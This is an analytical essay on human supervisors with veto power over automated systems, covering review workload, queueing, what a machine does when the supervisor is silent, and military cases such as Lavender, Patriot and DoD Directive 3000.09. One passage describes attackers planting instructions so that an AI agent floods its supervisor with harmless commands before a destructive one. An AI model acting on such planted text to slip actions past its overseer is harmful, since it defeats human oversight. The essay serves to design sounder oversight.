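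Twelve thousand a week is one every 50 seconds, day and night. A single analyst couldn't keep up, but 20 analysts on duty at all times would have about 17 minutes for each. The article warns that exhausted staff may rubber-stamp the system's recommendations. This is plausible but unproven, because the article is an opinion piece and gives no staffing numbers, review times or error rates to support it.

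Ukraine's Octopus interceptor drone destroys incoming Russian drones without waiting for a person to approve each interception. The Cipher Brief describes this as supervised autonomy, with firing decisions made in fractions of a second. Even if a supervisor formally has a veto, that is too little time to use it on an individual interception. The supervisor makes the real decisions earlier, by setting the rules and choosing when to turn the system on. The article argues that requiring approval for every interception during a mass attack could cause more deaths than it prevents. That argument is reasonable where only hostile drones are in the air, but weaker when friendly aircraft share the airspace, as they did over Iraq.

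The reports from Gaza also concern approvals. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described an AI system called Lavender that marked people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. According to the investigation, officers knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

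If those claims are accurate, the 20 seconds gave almost no protection against the most important error, which was mistaking someone for a militant. Among 1,000 people marked by the system, about 100 would have been misidentified, and checking only their sex would not have caught any of the men among them. More time would have helped only if the officer used it to examine the evidence that the person was a militant.

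The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said that its information systems are tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and military directives. That requirement doesn't rule out an officer's account of doing much less, but one anonymous account can't establish how common 20-second reviews were. Logs of how long reviewers spent on each target, what they opened and how many targets they rejected would be much better evidence, but the military has not published them.

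## How many actions can one supervisor oversee?

*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), a study from Coventry University, reports that estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person can supervise range from two to twelve. The estimates differ largely because some operators only watch, while others spend a minute or more resolving each problem. A veto also adds a deadline, since a supervisor who reaches an action too late cannot stop it.

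### Fan-out and waiting

Fan-out is the number of vehicles that one person can supervise effectively. The basic formula for it uses neglect time (NT), which is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the person then takes to bring performance back up.

*fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1*

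If each drone can fly alone for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one operator can oversee four drones, a fan-out of 4. The operator deals with each drone in turn, and the first needs help again just as the operator finishes with the fourth.

Real drones don't take turns so neatly, so Cummings and Mitchell add the time a vehicle spends waiting (WT), either in a queue or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem:

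*fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1*

If each drone in the example waits 30 seconds for attention, the fan-out drops from 4 to 2.5.

Cummings and Mitchell applied both formulas to the busier mission of their experiment with four armed drones. Including the waits cut the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the level of automation. The 36% cut was for the group with the veto. Operators in that group still lost time by failing to notice that a drone needed them, even though automatic firing should have left them with little queueing. Across all the groups, unnoticed problems caused 63% of the total delay in the quieter mission and 72% in the busier one.

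These percentages are rough because few people took part. Every operator had four drones, so the formula's results for any other number are extrapolations. The researchers also had to infer awareness from behaviour. They counted a problem as unnoticed when a drone needed attention and the operator was doing nothing, but the operator might have seen the problem and been thinking about it. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a forecast.

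Fan-out is also an imperfect guide to how many actions one supervisor can oversee with a veto. In the formula, a neglected drone performs worse until the operator gets to it, but nobody can make up for a missed veto. The average wait therefore matters less than how often a wait outlasts the veto window.

### From three drones to five

Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre (2004), in *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles*, tested 24 US Air Force Academy cadets with both three and five simulated drones, varying which came first. Each run lasted eight minutes. The cadets had five tasks, in order of priority: identify unknown aircraft, accept or reject new routes proposed by the computer, mark enemy tanks in photographs, respond to a warning light, and count symbols on the map.

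| Measure | 3 drones | 5 drones |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy tanks correctly marked | 92% | 92% |
| Warning lights handled correctly | 91% | 71% |
| Average time to accept or reject a new route | 6.10 seconds | 7.70 seconds |
| Average time to respond to an unknown aircraft | 8.48 seconds | 11.87 seconds |

The warning light had a deadline, like a veto window. When it turned yellow, the cadet had 10 seconds to click on it and copy a number. Failures rose from 9% to 29% with the two extra drones. But copying a number takes no judgement, and the light ranked fourth of the five tasks, so some cadets may have sensibly neglected it to keep up with the tanks.

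The route proposals were closer to a real decision. Cadets had to reject a route that entered a threat area or crossed another drone's path, and accept any other. With five drones, they took 26% longer to answer, perhaps because they were finishing something else when the proposal appeared. Nelson and colleagues don't report how often the answers were right, so it's unclear whether the cadets' judgement got worse or only slower.

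An extra 1.6 seconds can matter a lot when the window is short. In the illustrative model used earlier, the median supervisor needs 6 seconds. Raising that by the same proportion, to 7.6 seconds, cuts the share of supervisors who finish within 5 seconds from 38% to 24%. The share falls from 80% to 68% for a 10-second window, but only from 98% to 95% for a 20-second window.

An earlier study with the same simulator had found no significant difference between two drones and four, except in combination with other variables. The cadets worked in a quiet room, and none of their drones malfunctioned. Nelson and colleagues suspect that a fire or a missile hit on one drone would reduce the sensible number to two or three.

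### When reviews overlap

A supervisor can fall behind even when there is, on average, enough time for every action. Suppose each review takes 8 seconds and actions arrive at random, with an average gap of *g* seconds. The chance that at least one more action arrives during a review is

*1 − e^(−8/g)*

With an average gap of 30 seconds, another action arrives during 23% of reviews. With a gap of 10 seconds, it happens during 55%.

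The table uses standard queueing formulas to estimate how this affects the veto. It assumes 20-second windows, no display or command delays, and a supervisor who reviews actions in order of arrival and finishes each review even if the action's window has closed.

| Average gap between actions | Share of time busy | Another action arrives during a review | Average wait before a review starts | Reviews finished too late |
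|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 27% | 23% | 1.5 seconds | 2% |
| 16 seconds | 50% | 39% | 4 seconds | 10% |
| 11.4 seconds | 70% | 50% | 9 seconds | 29% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 55% | 16 seconds | 46% |

The workload triples from the top row to the bottom, but the share of late reviews rises more than twentyfold. The supervisor in the bottom row still has 12 free minutes in every hour, but they don't help because they come when nothing is waiting.

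A real supervisor would probably skip actions whose windows had closed. The remaining reviews would then be more punctual, but some actions would get no review. Real actions can also arrive in clusters, as when several aircraft attack together, which causes more overlap than random arrivals do.

### Limits a designer can set

Operators often fail to limit their own workload. *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which 16 people directed teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots that fetched objects from a building. They had eight minutes, and lost a point for every robot still inside at the end. Scores were highest with four to six robots, but the number of robots left inside kept rising with team size. Anyone given eight robots could have left two idle, but only three people used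 fewer than they had. This is a good argument for having the system limit workload.

The simplest limit is a cap on the number of windows open at once. With a cap of one, the machine can't announce a second action until the first window has closed, so reviews never overlap. However, back-to-back 20-second windows allow only 180 actions an hour, and 360 arrive in the table's bottom row. If the supervisor could approve actions early, closing each window after an 8-second review, 450 would fit. But a hurried supervisor could also use the approve button to clear the screen without reviewing the actions.

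A designer can also stagger the actions. If they arrived exactly 10 seconds apart, 8-second reviews would never overlap, although the supervisor would be just as busy as in the bottom row. A computer that plans routes for four drones can often have them reach their targets at different times. It should probably do this automatically, since the operators in the MIT experiment who rearranged the timetable by hand neglected their drones. Air traffic planners also leave room for bunching. *Methods to Describe Sector Capacity* gives the example of a block of airspace where controllers can safely handle 45 aircraft an hour in smooth, level traffic. Planners might reduce the figure to 38 to allow for waves of traffic, or to 30 if they expect many flights to and from a seasonal airport.

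When the machine can't choose when actions arise, it can queue those the supervisor isn't ready to review. Each countdown starts only when the action reaches the front, so the supervisor always gets the full veto window. A queue can handle a temporary surge, but it keeps growing if actions arrive faster than the supervisor can review them. The evidence for an action can also go out of date while it waits, so the machine should check it again before starting the countdown. Queues don't work for actions that can't wait, such as intercepting incoming missiles.

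The order of the queue also matters. Crandall and colleagues used a computer model to predict which robot an operator should attend to next, and concluded that operators should use such predictions as guidance they can override. A veto queue could similarly put the most urgent or dangerous action first but let the supervisor open another one.

#### The 70% ceiling

Designers can also limit the share of time a supervisor is busy, usually to 70%. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse above that level, but they didn't test it themselves. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings ran an experiment with 74 people, reported in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, and found that vehicles waited longer for attention when their operators were busier. That supports having a limit but doesn't show that it should be 70%.

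Air traffic control uses the same number. Russo's *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology* describes how EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organization, estimates the capacity of a block of airspace by simulating the controller's tasks. It treats 42 minutes of recorded work in an hour, or 70%, as overload. The other 18 minutes allow for recovery and for work the simulation can't count, such as general radar monitoring. EUROCONTROL settled on 70% by adjusting its model during its first studies, alongside real-time simulations.

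Other countries use different thresholds. In ICAO's *Airspace Capacity* (2025), a record of questions and answers from a meeting of the UN aviation agency, a questioner puts the threshold at 60% in Brazil and Saudi Arabia and 90% in the United States. Vern Payne, answering for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said that American automation relieves controllers of other duties and leaves them more time to keep aircraft apart. The right percentage therefore depends on which tasks count as work and how much uncounted work remains.

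For a short veto window, a 70% limit on the supervisor's busy time looks much too high. In the example, a supervisor who is busy 70% of the time finishes 29% of reviews too late. To keep late reviews below 1%, actions would have to arrive about 40 seconds apart on average, which would keep the supervisor busy only 20% of the time. A longer window would allow a higher limit because each action could wait longer for review.

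#### More supervisors

Adding a second supervisor can cut late reviews by more than half. If the machine randomly splits the stream of actions in the table's bottom row between two supervisors, each gets an action every 20 seconds on average, and late reviews fall from 46% to 5%. The two supervisors review different actions, so the improvement doesn't depend on one catching what the other missed. But each sees only part of the situation. One supervisor might let an attack proceed because only the other has seen the message about a friendly patrol nearby.

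### Too little to do

A supervisor who is busy 20% of the time has 48 minutes in every hour with nothing to review. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) studied how people behave when they have little to do. Thirty participants, three at a time in a mock control room, each supervised a group of simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The vehicles found and tracked targets with little help, so the mission required work for only 1.87% of the time. Participants created extra searches and revised plans beyond what the mission required, and were busy for 11.4% of the time.

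Hart estimated from video recordings that participants focused on the screen for 34% of the four-hour session and watched it while doing something else, such as eating, for 22%. They ignored it for the other 44%, when they read, checked email or talked, even though the best performer would win a $250 gift card. Their attention also declined over the session.

Some participants did better than people in an earlier, busier version of the experiment, and some did worse. Participants who focused more on the screen tended to score higher, but the link was only marginally significant (p = 0.056).

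Those results are less reassuring for a veto. In Hart's simulation, the vehicles couldn't fire without the operator's approval, so an operator who was reading a book only delayed the shot. If a veto window had opened at a random moment, there would have been a 44% chance that the participant was paying no attention, and the alert would have had to get their attention before they could begin a review.

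Shorter shifts may not be enough to prevent boredom. Hart cites a study in which even four-hour shifts left crews of the Predator, a US military drone, bored and tired. Giving the supervisor useful work, such as planning the next mission, might hold their attention better, provided they can drop that work as soon as a veto window opens.

Spare time can also lead people to interfere. In the Coventry study, 24 participants monitored between three and nine simulated self-driving cars and passed any that needed help to another operator. They did best with five to seven cars and could manage nine for a while. With only three, they tended to micromanage and handed over cars that didn't need help. A needless handover is like a false veto, so a very light load could lead a supervisor to cancel more correct actions.

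Some companies propose far more than five to seven cars per operator. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review of remote driving, reports that some commercial models propose one remote operator for more than 30 vehicles. The review calls it optimistic to assume that remote operators can easily replace safety staff in the vehicle.

### One person and a hundred robots

Some military trials have given one person far more machines than any of these experiments did. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the OFFSET programme, which tested swarms of small ground robots and drones at urban training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied the commander of one such swarm during the final exercise. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander completed the missions.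 Adams says in Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that each overload lasted only a few minutes.

The team had designed its system for up to 250 vehicles, not a maximum of 100, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). The last exercise for a different system in the programme, described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), was meant to test whether one operator could command more than 150.

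These numbers are possible because the commander gives orders to groups. In a press release from Oregon State University, Adams explains that commanders chose a "play", as a quarterback does in American football, and could make minor adjustments to it. They didn't drive individual vehicles. Under the fan-out formula, one person can direct ten groups if each play takes one minute to choose and adjust and then runs for nine minutes. With ten robots in each group, that makes a hundred robots.

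Suppose instead that each of the hundred robots announced one action every ten minutes, and each action took 8 seconds to review. The commander would need 800 seconds to review the actions announced in each 600-second period. If reviewing took up no more than 20% of the commander's time, the limit that kept late reviews below 1%, one person could cover only 15 robots.

The results Adams and colleagues summarize cover workload and completed missions. Neither measure shows whether the commander would have noticed one robot about to do the wrong thing, and a mission can succeed even if several robots make mistakes. A few minutes of overload may be acceptable for someone directing plays, but in three minutes nine 20-second veto windows can open and close one after another.

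Newer laboratory studies of swarms leave the same gap. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of up to 24 drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight lowered it. Workload ratings tended to stay high after a small reduction in the swarm, which suggests that a supervisor may need time to recover after a busy spell. Hunt and colleagues consider a single swarm size for all operators impractical because the limit depends so much on the task. Spotting a missing drone also differs from judging an action, and they acknowledge that software could often do the spotting.

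In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), participants controlled a swarm either directly or through a robot that herded the others. On a 21-point scale, they rated their workload at 9.66 with the helper and 11.87 without it. A lower workload could leave more time to check individual actions, but the ratings don't measure whether people would use the time that way.

This research has long lacked evidence about single actions. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a report by a group of universities for the FAA, reviewed about 100 papers on supervising several drones. ASSURE found no field studies of the kinds of missions companies plan to fly. Very few of the evaluations measured safety, such as collisions or lost drones, and many relied on people's own ratings of workload, trust and awareness. ASSURE concluded that researchers had to fill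 these gaps before the FAA could lift its ban on one person operating several drones at once.

A supervisor of AI agents can run out of review time just as the swarm commander does. Ten coding agents that each issue one command a minute produce 100 commands in ten minutes, and reviewing each for 8 seconds would again take 800 seconds when only 600 are available. The supervisor could queue the commands, but the agents would then spend much of their time waiting. Approving each agent's plan instead takes far less time, much as choosing a play does, but an agent can still run a harmful command while carrying out a sensible plan.

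## What should the system do if the supervisor stays silent?

An overloaded supervisor leaves some actions unanswered, so the designer must decide in advance what the machine does with them. Default-to-execute makes sense when delay is harmful and errors are rare or mild. Default-to-hold makes sense when a wrong action would be much worse than a late one. The choice also depends on why the supervisor is silent. Under default-to-execute, silence counts as agreement, even when the supervisor is distracted, busy with another case or cut off by a broken link.

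Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, experienced this mistake on an expressway near Tokyo. He was trying out cars with lane-keeping support, which helps the driver stay in the middle of the lane, and like many car owners he hadn't read the manual closely. *Human Interaction with Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, Furukawa and Itoh, 2005) recounts that he heard a voice message but didn't understand it. The car was announcing that it would hand the steering back to him in a few seconds, because its sensors suggested that he wasn't actively steering. He didn't object, so the car switched the support off. At the next gentle curve he waited for the car to steer, and it went straight across the lane boundary.

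A designer can easily rule out some explanations for silence. Regular test signals between the machine and the control station would reveal a broken link. A button for acknowledging the announcement would show that somebody had seen it, but not that they had finished judging the action.

### Comparing the two costs

Let *q* be the chance that an action is wrong, given that the supervisor has stayed silent. Let *H* be the harm that a wrong action does and *D* the cost of holding back a right one. A machine that acts on silence causes an average loss of *qH*. A machine that holds causes an average loss of *(1 − q)D*. Acting on silence is therefore better only if

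*(1 − q)D > qH*, or equivalently *H / D < (1 − q) / q*

If 1% of unanswered actions are wrong, acting on silence is worthwhile only when a wrong action does less than 99 times the harm of delaying a correct one. At 5%, the limit falls to 19 times. Suppose that holding a coding agent's command delays a programmer by ten minutes and that 1% of unanswered commands are wrong. Acting on silence is then worthwhile if a wrong command would lose less than 990 minutes, or 16.5 hours, of work. Overwriting a file that takes an hour to restore is well within that limit, but wiping a company's customer records is not.

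*q* differs from the machine's overall error rate because an attentive supervisor cancels some of the wrong actions before the window closes. In an earlier example, a machine made 5 errors in 1,000 actions, and its supervisor cancelled 80% of the wrong actions and 5% of the right ones. The table compares that supervisor with two others. The middle row is based on Hart's four-hour experiment, in which participants were at least partly watching the screen 56% of the time, and on the assumption that an inattentive supervisor cancels nothing.

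| Supervisor | Unanswered actions that are wrong | Acting on silence is better if a wrong action is |
|---|---|---|
| Always attentive | 0.11% | less than 945 times as bad as a delay |
| Attentive 56% of the time | 0.28% | less than 350 times as bad |
| Absent or cut off | 0.50% | less than 199 times as bad |

The system can be justified in acting even when the supervisor is silent because they are absent, provided its errors are rare and mild enough. But a designer who assumes the supervisor is always watching when nobody is will accept nearly five times too much harm.

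*H* should be an average that includes the worst cases. Suppose 99 out of 100 wrong actions are 10 times as bad as a delay, and the other is 10,000 times as bad. The average is then about 110 times, so at a *q* of 1% the machine should hold, even though the typical error does little harm. *D* also varies. It is small if the machine can act a few minutes later, but equals the whole value of the action if waiting means the machine can no longer act.

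### Acting first and telling the human

The best argument against waiting for an answer is that the delay can cause an accident. In 1997, Inagaki, Makoto Itoh and Neville Moray proposed level 6.5, which has no veto window, for emergencies where waiting is dangerous. The computer still announces the action as it performs it, so that the person isn't surprised.

*Computer Simulation for the Design of Authority in the Adaptive Cruise Control* (Inagaki and Furukawa, 2004) tested the idea on simulated drivers. Each car followed another at 100 km/h, using a cruise control that could brake only gently. At the end of every trip, the car in front braked hard. The study compared three responses, running each 5,000 times at two following distances.

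| Response to the emergency | Collisions at 80 metres | Collisions at 50 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Alert the driver, who must brake (level 4) | 1,300 | 1,478 |
| Alert the driver, then brake hard after 2 seconds unless the driver objects (level 6) | 0 | 1,280 |
| Alert the driver and brake hard at once (level 6.5) | 0 | 0 |

At 80 metres the two-second wait did no harm, but at 50 metres a quarter of the trips ended in a collision. The 1,280 collisions equal the number of simulated drivers who had become inactive (1,218) or panicked (62), and the model assumed that neither group would brake. Inagaki and Furukawa doubt that cutting the wait to one second would be sensible, because a driver could hardly notice the alert, understand it and respond in that time. The car would still lose braking distance while it waited.

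These results depend heavily on the assumptions about drivers. In the runs above, a driver relaxed by one step after ten uneventful slowdowns in a row. When the researchers raised that to twenty, the collisions at level 6 fell from 1,280 to 7. Every trip also ended in a real emergency, which makes *q* zero, so the inequality favours acting however bad a wrong action would be. A real car sometimes brakes for an obstacle that isn't there and risks being hit from behind. The simulation therefore measures the harm a veto window can do but not its benefit, which is that the driver can stop a wrong action.

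Inagaki and colleagues also tested 20 students in a driving simulator. The students took 1.62 seconds to brake before they had an alert system, 1.29 seconds once they were used to one, and 2.63 seconds when it then failed to sound an alert. They had apparently come to take silence as a sign that nothing was wrong. This supports the claim that people can't always serve as the backup, though the students had no veto.

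#### Rejected take-offs

An engine failure during take-off is a harder test of level 6.5 because the alert can be false. If an engine fails below the take-off's decision speed, called V1, the pilot should stop, but above V1 the pilot should continue because there may not be enough runway left to stop. Close to V1, the pilot has a second or two to recognize the alert, decide and start slowing down.

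In *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, Inagaki (2005) describes his mathematical analysis of who should make this decision. He concludes that the pilot should make it if the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should make it if the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between those speeds, the answer depends on the situation. The analysis allowed for false alerts and assigned a penalty to each kind of wrong decision, so it supports automatic action better than the braking simulation does. But it gives the computer clear authority only in the last moments before V1.

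Inagaki and two colleagues followed this up in a flight simulator. Some participants overran the runway when they kept full authority, even with explicit instructions on a display to go or abort, but none did when the computer could take over.

Inagaki (1995) had already used probability in *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation* to argue against insisting on human control in every situation. But keeping a veto doesn't always slow the work down. He and two other researchers later compared levels 5, 6 and 7 in a simulation of a nuclear plant's emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube. Level 6, which keeps the veto, finished the procedure fastest on average, while level 7 put the least mental load on the operator.

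People may also resist a machine that acts without them. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, asked participants to rate their trust in automation that took safety actions without letting them intervene. Trust held steady when the automation was always right, but tended to fall when it was highly reliable but made some mistakes. Trust also fell when participants disagreed with automation that was correct. The ratings don't show whether operators would switch such a system off, but a designer should expect some to try.

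#### When a missing answer is a reason to act

Auto-GCAS, a ground-collision avoidance system on some combat aircraft, uses default-to-execute. It warns the pilot to pull up, and if the pilot doesn't respond, it pulls the aircraft up itself. A pilot who ignores the warning may be unconscious or disoriented. Pulling up unnecessarily usually does little harm, while failing to pull up can kill the pilot, so silence is a good reason for this system to act.

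Inagaki makes a related argument about the crash near Cali. When the ground alarm sounded, the pilot pulled up and applied full thrust, but the speed brakes (panels that increase drag) stayed out because nobody had commanded the computer to retract them. Inagaki thinks automatic retraction could have prevented the crash, since a pilot would hardly ever want full thrust and speed brakes together. He would let a machine take life-saving actions without a command if the operator had approved them beforehand. The operator would then have given real consent, but only for situations that somebody foresaw.

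Defences against incoming projectiles are the clearest military case for acting when the supervisor stays silent. Trophy, which protects armoured vehicles, has only milliseconds to stop a rocket, so it could not do so if it waited for an answer. Few harmless objects fly at a vehicle as fast as a rocket does, so Trophy probably seldom fires by mistake, although the interception could still injure soldiers nearby.

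Patriot is a harder case because friendly aircraft use the same airspace. In the 2003 war, 2 of 11 US Patriot engagements were wrong. If the same share of unanswered engagements were wrong, firing on silence would be better only if a wrong shot were less than 4.5 times as bad as failing to stop a missile. A commander defending a crowded barracks might judge that it is. But with so few engagements, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The limit would be 49 times at the low end and slightly less than one at the high end. Without a better estimate of *q*, we can't use the inequality to decide which default Patriot should have.

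### Designs between holding and acting

A machine can take steps that it can undo while it waits. A coding agent can move files to a holding folder and delete them only after somebody confirms. An armed drone can fly to its target and circle. These steps leave less to do once the supervisor answers, so waiting loses less time, and they avoid most of the harm if the answer is no. Steps that involve weapons still need care, because other people react to them. In 2003, an American F-16 attacked the radar of a Patriot battery that had targeted it but hadn't fired.

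A pause button helps a supervisor who is paying attention but hasn't decided. In the illustrative model with a median decision time of 6 seconds, 38% of supervisors decide within a 5-second window. If pressing the button adds 10 seconds, and everyone who needs it presses in time, 94% decide before the window closes. The button also makes the remaining silence easier to interpret, because an undecided supervisor would probably have pressed it. It doesn't help a supervisor who has left the room, so the designer still has to choose what the system does when no one presses anything.

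Another option is to hold only for the kinds of target where a mistake would be worst. The Department of Defense did this in the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, which let supervised autonomous weapons defend occupied bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, but not select humans as targets. But the machine usually has to identify the target type itself. A rule to fire at missiles and hold for aircraft would not have protected the Tornado, because the computer had classified it as a missile. A coding agent can make the same kind of mistake with a harmless-looking script that contains a command to delete files.

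The machine can also pass an unanswered case to a second supervisor. Suppose each of two supervisors is paying attention 56% of the time, independently of the other, and doesn't notice alerts the rest of the time. One supervisor with a 20-second window has a 55% chance of finishing the review. If the two supervisors get 10 seconds each, one after the other, the chance that at least one finishes rises to 70%. Splitting the window helps here because inattention is a bigger problem than slowness. It would help less if the review took longer, and it wouldn't help at all if a single broken link cut off both supervisors.

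### Jamming and decoys

An enemy who knows the default can exploit it by jamming the link between the supervisor and the weapon. If the default is to fire, the supervisor can no longer veto the weapon's mistakes. If the default is to hold fire, jamming disables the weapon without destroying it, and the enemy can then send a real missile.

Decoys can have a similar effect even when the link works, because they use up the supervisor's time. In the earlier queueing example, going from one announcement every 30 seconds to one every 10 raised the share of late reviews from 2% to 46%. With default-to-execute, nearly half the actions would then go ahead without a timely review, and the weapon might waste interceptors on decoys or hit a friendly aircraft among them. With default-to-hold, nearly half the correct interceptions wouldn't happen in time.

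An enemy can also choose when to cause the silence, which makes the normal value of *q* misleading. In the table above, 0.5% of proposed actions were wrong when the supervisor was cut off, so acting was better up to a harm ratio of 199. If the enemy jams the link mainly when the system has mistaken a civilian aircraft for a missile, so that 20% of the actions proposed during jamming are wrong, the limit drops to 4. In a letter to the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned of a similar danger, that adversaries could deliberately trigger incidents.

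Keeping the supervisor close to the weapon reduces the danger of jamming. A ship's crew can cancel a shot through a cable, while the operator of a distant drone depends on radio. Decoys are harder to deal with because they can overload a supervisor anywhere. Attackers could also try to keep a supervisor from vetoing an AI agent's commands in time, for example by planting instructions that make the agent issue many harmless commands before a destructive one, or by timing the destructive command for the middle of the night.

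### What Directive 3000.09 requires

US policy favours stopping if the operator stays silent once a weapon goes beyond what they intended. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) calls for testing, training and other measures to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete an engagement within the intended time, area and other constraints. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The directive also calls for weapons to work as intended against enemies who adapt and use realistic countermeasures, which would reasonably include jamming and decoys.

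Paul Scharre (2023), of the think tank Center for a New American Security, compared this text with the 2012 version. The older version limited only the time frame, so the newer one covers more ways of exceeding the operator's intentions. But the older version required measures that would "ensure" the right behaviour, while the newer one requires measures that "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre considers a softer requirement.

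The 2012 version, as amended in 2017, had a rule for lost communications. It covered semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles, meaning weapons that engage only targets a human has selected. If communications failed or deteriorated, such a weapon could attack only targets that an authorized operator had already selected. This rule would not have solved the problem in the MIT drone simulator, where headquarters withdrew targets during the mission. A drone that lost its link before the withdrawal reached it could have attacked the withdrawn target without breaking the rule. The 2023 limits would prevent this only if the commander had required a working link or a recent confirmation of the order.

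Neither rule covers the case where the link works, the weapon is within its limits, and the operator doesn't respond. A designer could follow both rules and still choose either default.

The policy may soon change. As of March 2026, the directive had last been updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise it within 90 days. His memorandum, NSPM-11, also directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and reverses several Biden-era oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). In the letter sent a week later, Gallego asked what safeguards would accompany a revision that shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement.

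NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text by early December, so the 2023 directive is the latest publicly known version. Congress may also set its own requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a House committee approved a bill that would require the Pentagon to update the directive, while a Senate committee's version is more specific about what the rules should contain. It was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate's proposals.

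Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. With a change of policy, the Pentagon could quickly switch those weapons from holding to executing when the supervisor stays silent, without building anything new.

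## Should the supervisor's authority vary with the situation?

A weapon crew may want its system to fire at an incoming rocket unless the crew vetoes it, but to fire at an aircraft only if the crew approves. Graded autonomy modes, which are named levels of machine authority, allow this because the system can switch between them by task or situation. There is a good case for giving a machine more authority over some kinds of action than others, within limits people set beforehand. The case for letting it raise its own authority when the supervisor falls behind is much weaker.

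### Four levels on a Dutch warship

A warship's crew uses software called a combat management system to follow nearby aircraft and vessels, decide which are dangerous, and fire on them. The system keeps a record, called a track, of each aircraft or vessel. Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft (2009), in *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*, proposed that the computer assess every track independently of the crew, as an extra team member would. De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, describe the four levels of authority this allows.

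| Level | What the computer does | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| ADVICE | Shows its own assessment when the officer asks for it | Officer |
| CONSENT | Also warns the officer when the two assessments differ | Officer |
| VETO | Acts on its own assessment and alerts the officer, who can intervene | Computer |
| SYSTEM | Takes over the task entirely | Computer |

CONSENT here doesn't mean management by consent, because the computer doesn't request permission to act. VETO is close to management by exception, but de Greef and Arciszewski don't specify a veto window, so the alert could come just as the action starts.

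The level of automation can differ for each task and track. The tasks include working out what type of craft a track is, identifying it as friendly, neutral or hostile, judging the threat, and engaging it. For example, the computer could identify airliners by itself at SYSTEM while the officer identifies everything else. Users also set lower and upper bounds on automation in advance, which Arciszewski and colleagues call working agreements. A captain could use one to cap automation at ADVICE for engaging aircraft.

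### What makes the computer take over

Within those bounds, the computer takes on more work in two situations. One is when the officer has missed or postponed something urgent about a single track, which de Greef and Arciszewski call local aiding. For example, a hostile missile may have come within a certain distance without anyone engaging it, or an unidentified aircraft may have crossed a line called the identification safety range.

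A distance is a convenient trigger, but what the officer needs is time:

*time to respond = (trigger range − range at which the ship must fire) / closing speed*

If the trigger lies 9 kilometres beyond the point where the ship must fire, the officer has 30 seconds to decide when a missile is flying at 300 metres per second, but only 10 seconds when it is flying at 900. A trigger based on flight time would give the officer the same window in both cases.

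Global aiding is for an officer with too much work overall. The computer looks for slow responses, growing disagreement between its assessments and the officer's, many tracks, and a large share of tracks that are unknown, suspect or hostile. It then takes over the tasks the officer can give up with the least loss of awareness, and gives work back when activity is low.

Response time alone is a poor trigger for giving the computer more authority. In *A Closed-Loop Adaptive System for Command and Control*, De Greef and Arciszewski (2007) tried it on recordings of a Dutch warfare officer who took 32.9 seconds on average to acknowledge a signal from the computer. Their rule would have raised the computer's authority whenever a response took longer than 35.9 seconds, the average plus one standard error. In one scenario, 7 of 21 responses did. A standard error measures the uncertainty in an average,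 which is much smaller than the normal variation between single responses, so the rule would often react to ordinary delays. They concluded that the computer should also count tracks and predict how many will soon enter the officer's sector.

In the same recordings, a third of the responses in that scenario would have missed a 30-second deadline, which is a reason for caution about short veto windows. However, the signals had no deadline, and the officer would probably have answered some of them sooner with a countdown running.

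Global aiding can also defeat the purpose of a veto. If the computer responds to an overloaded officer by switching from asking for approval to acting unless vetoed, it relies on the veto when the officer has the least time to use it. Taking some actions away from the officer completely helps more. In the earlier queueing example, letting the computer handle a random half of the actions at SYSTEM would cut late reviews from 46% to 5%, as much as adding a second supervisor would. The supervisor would have no say over the actions the computer handles, so those should be ones that do little harm if they are wrong.

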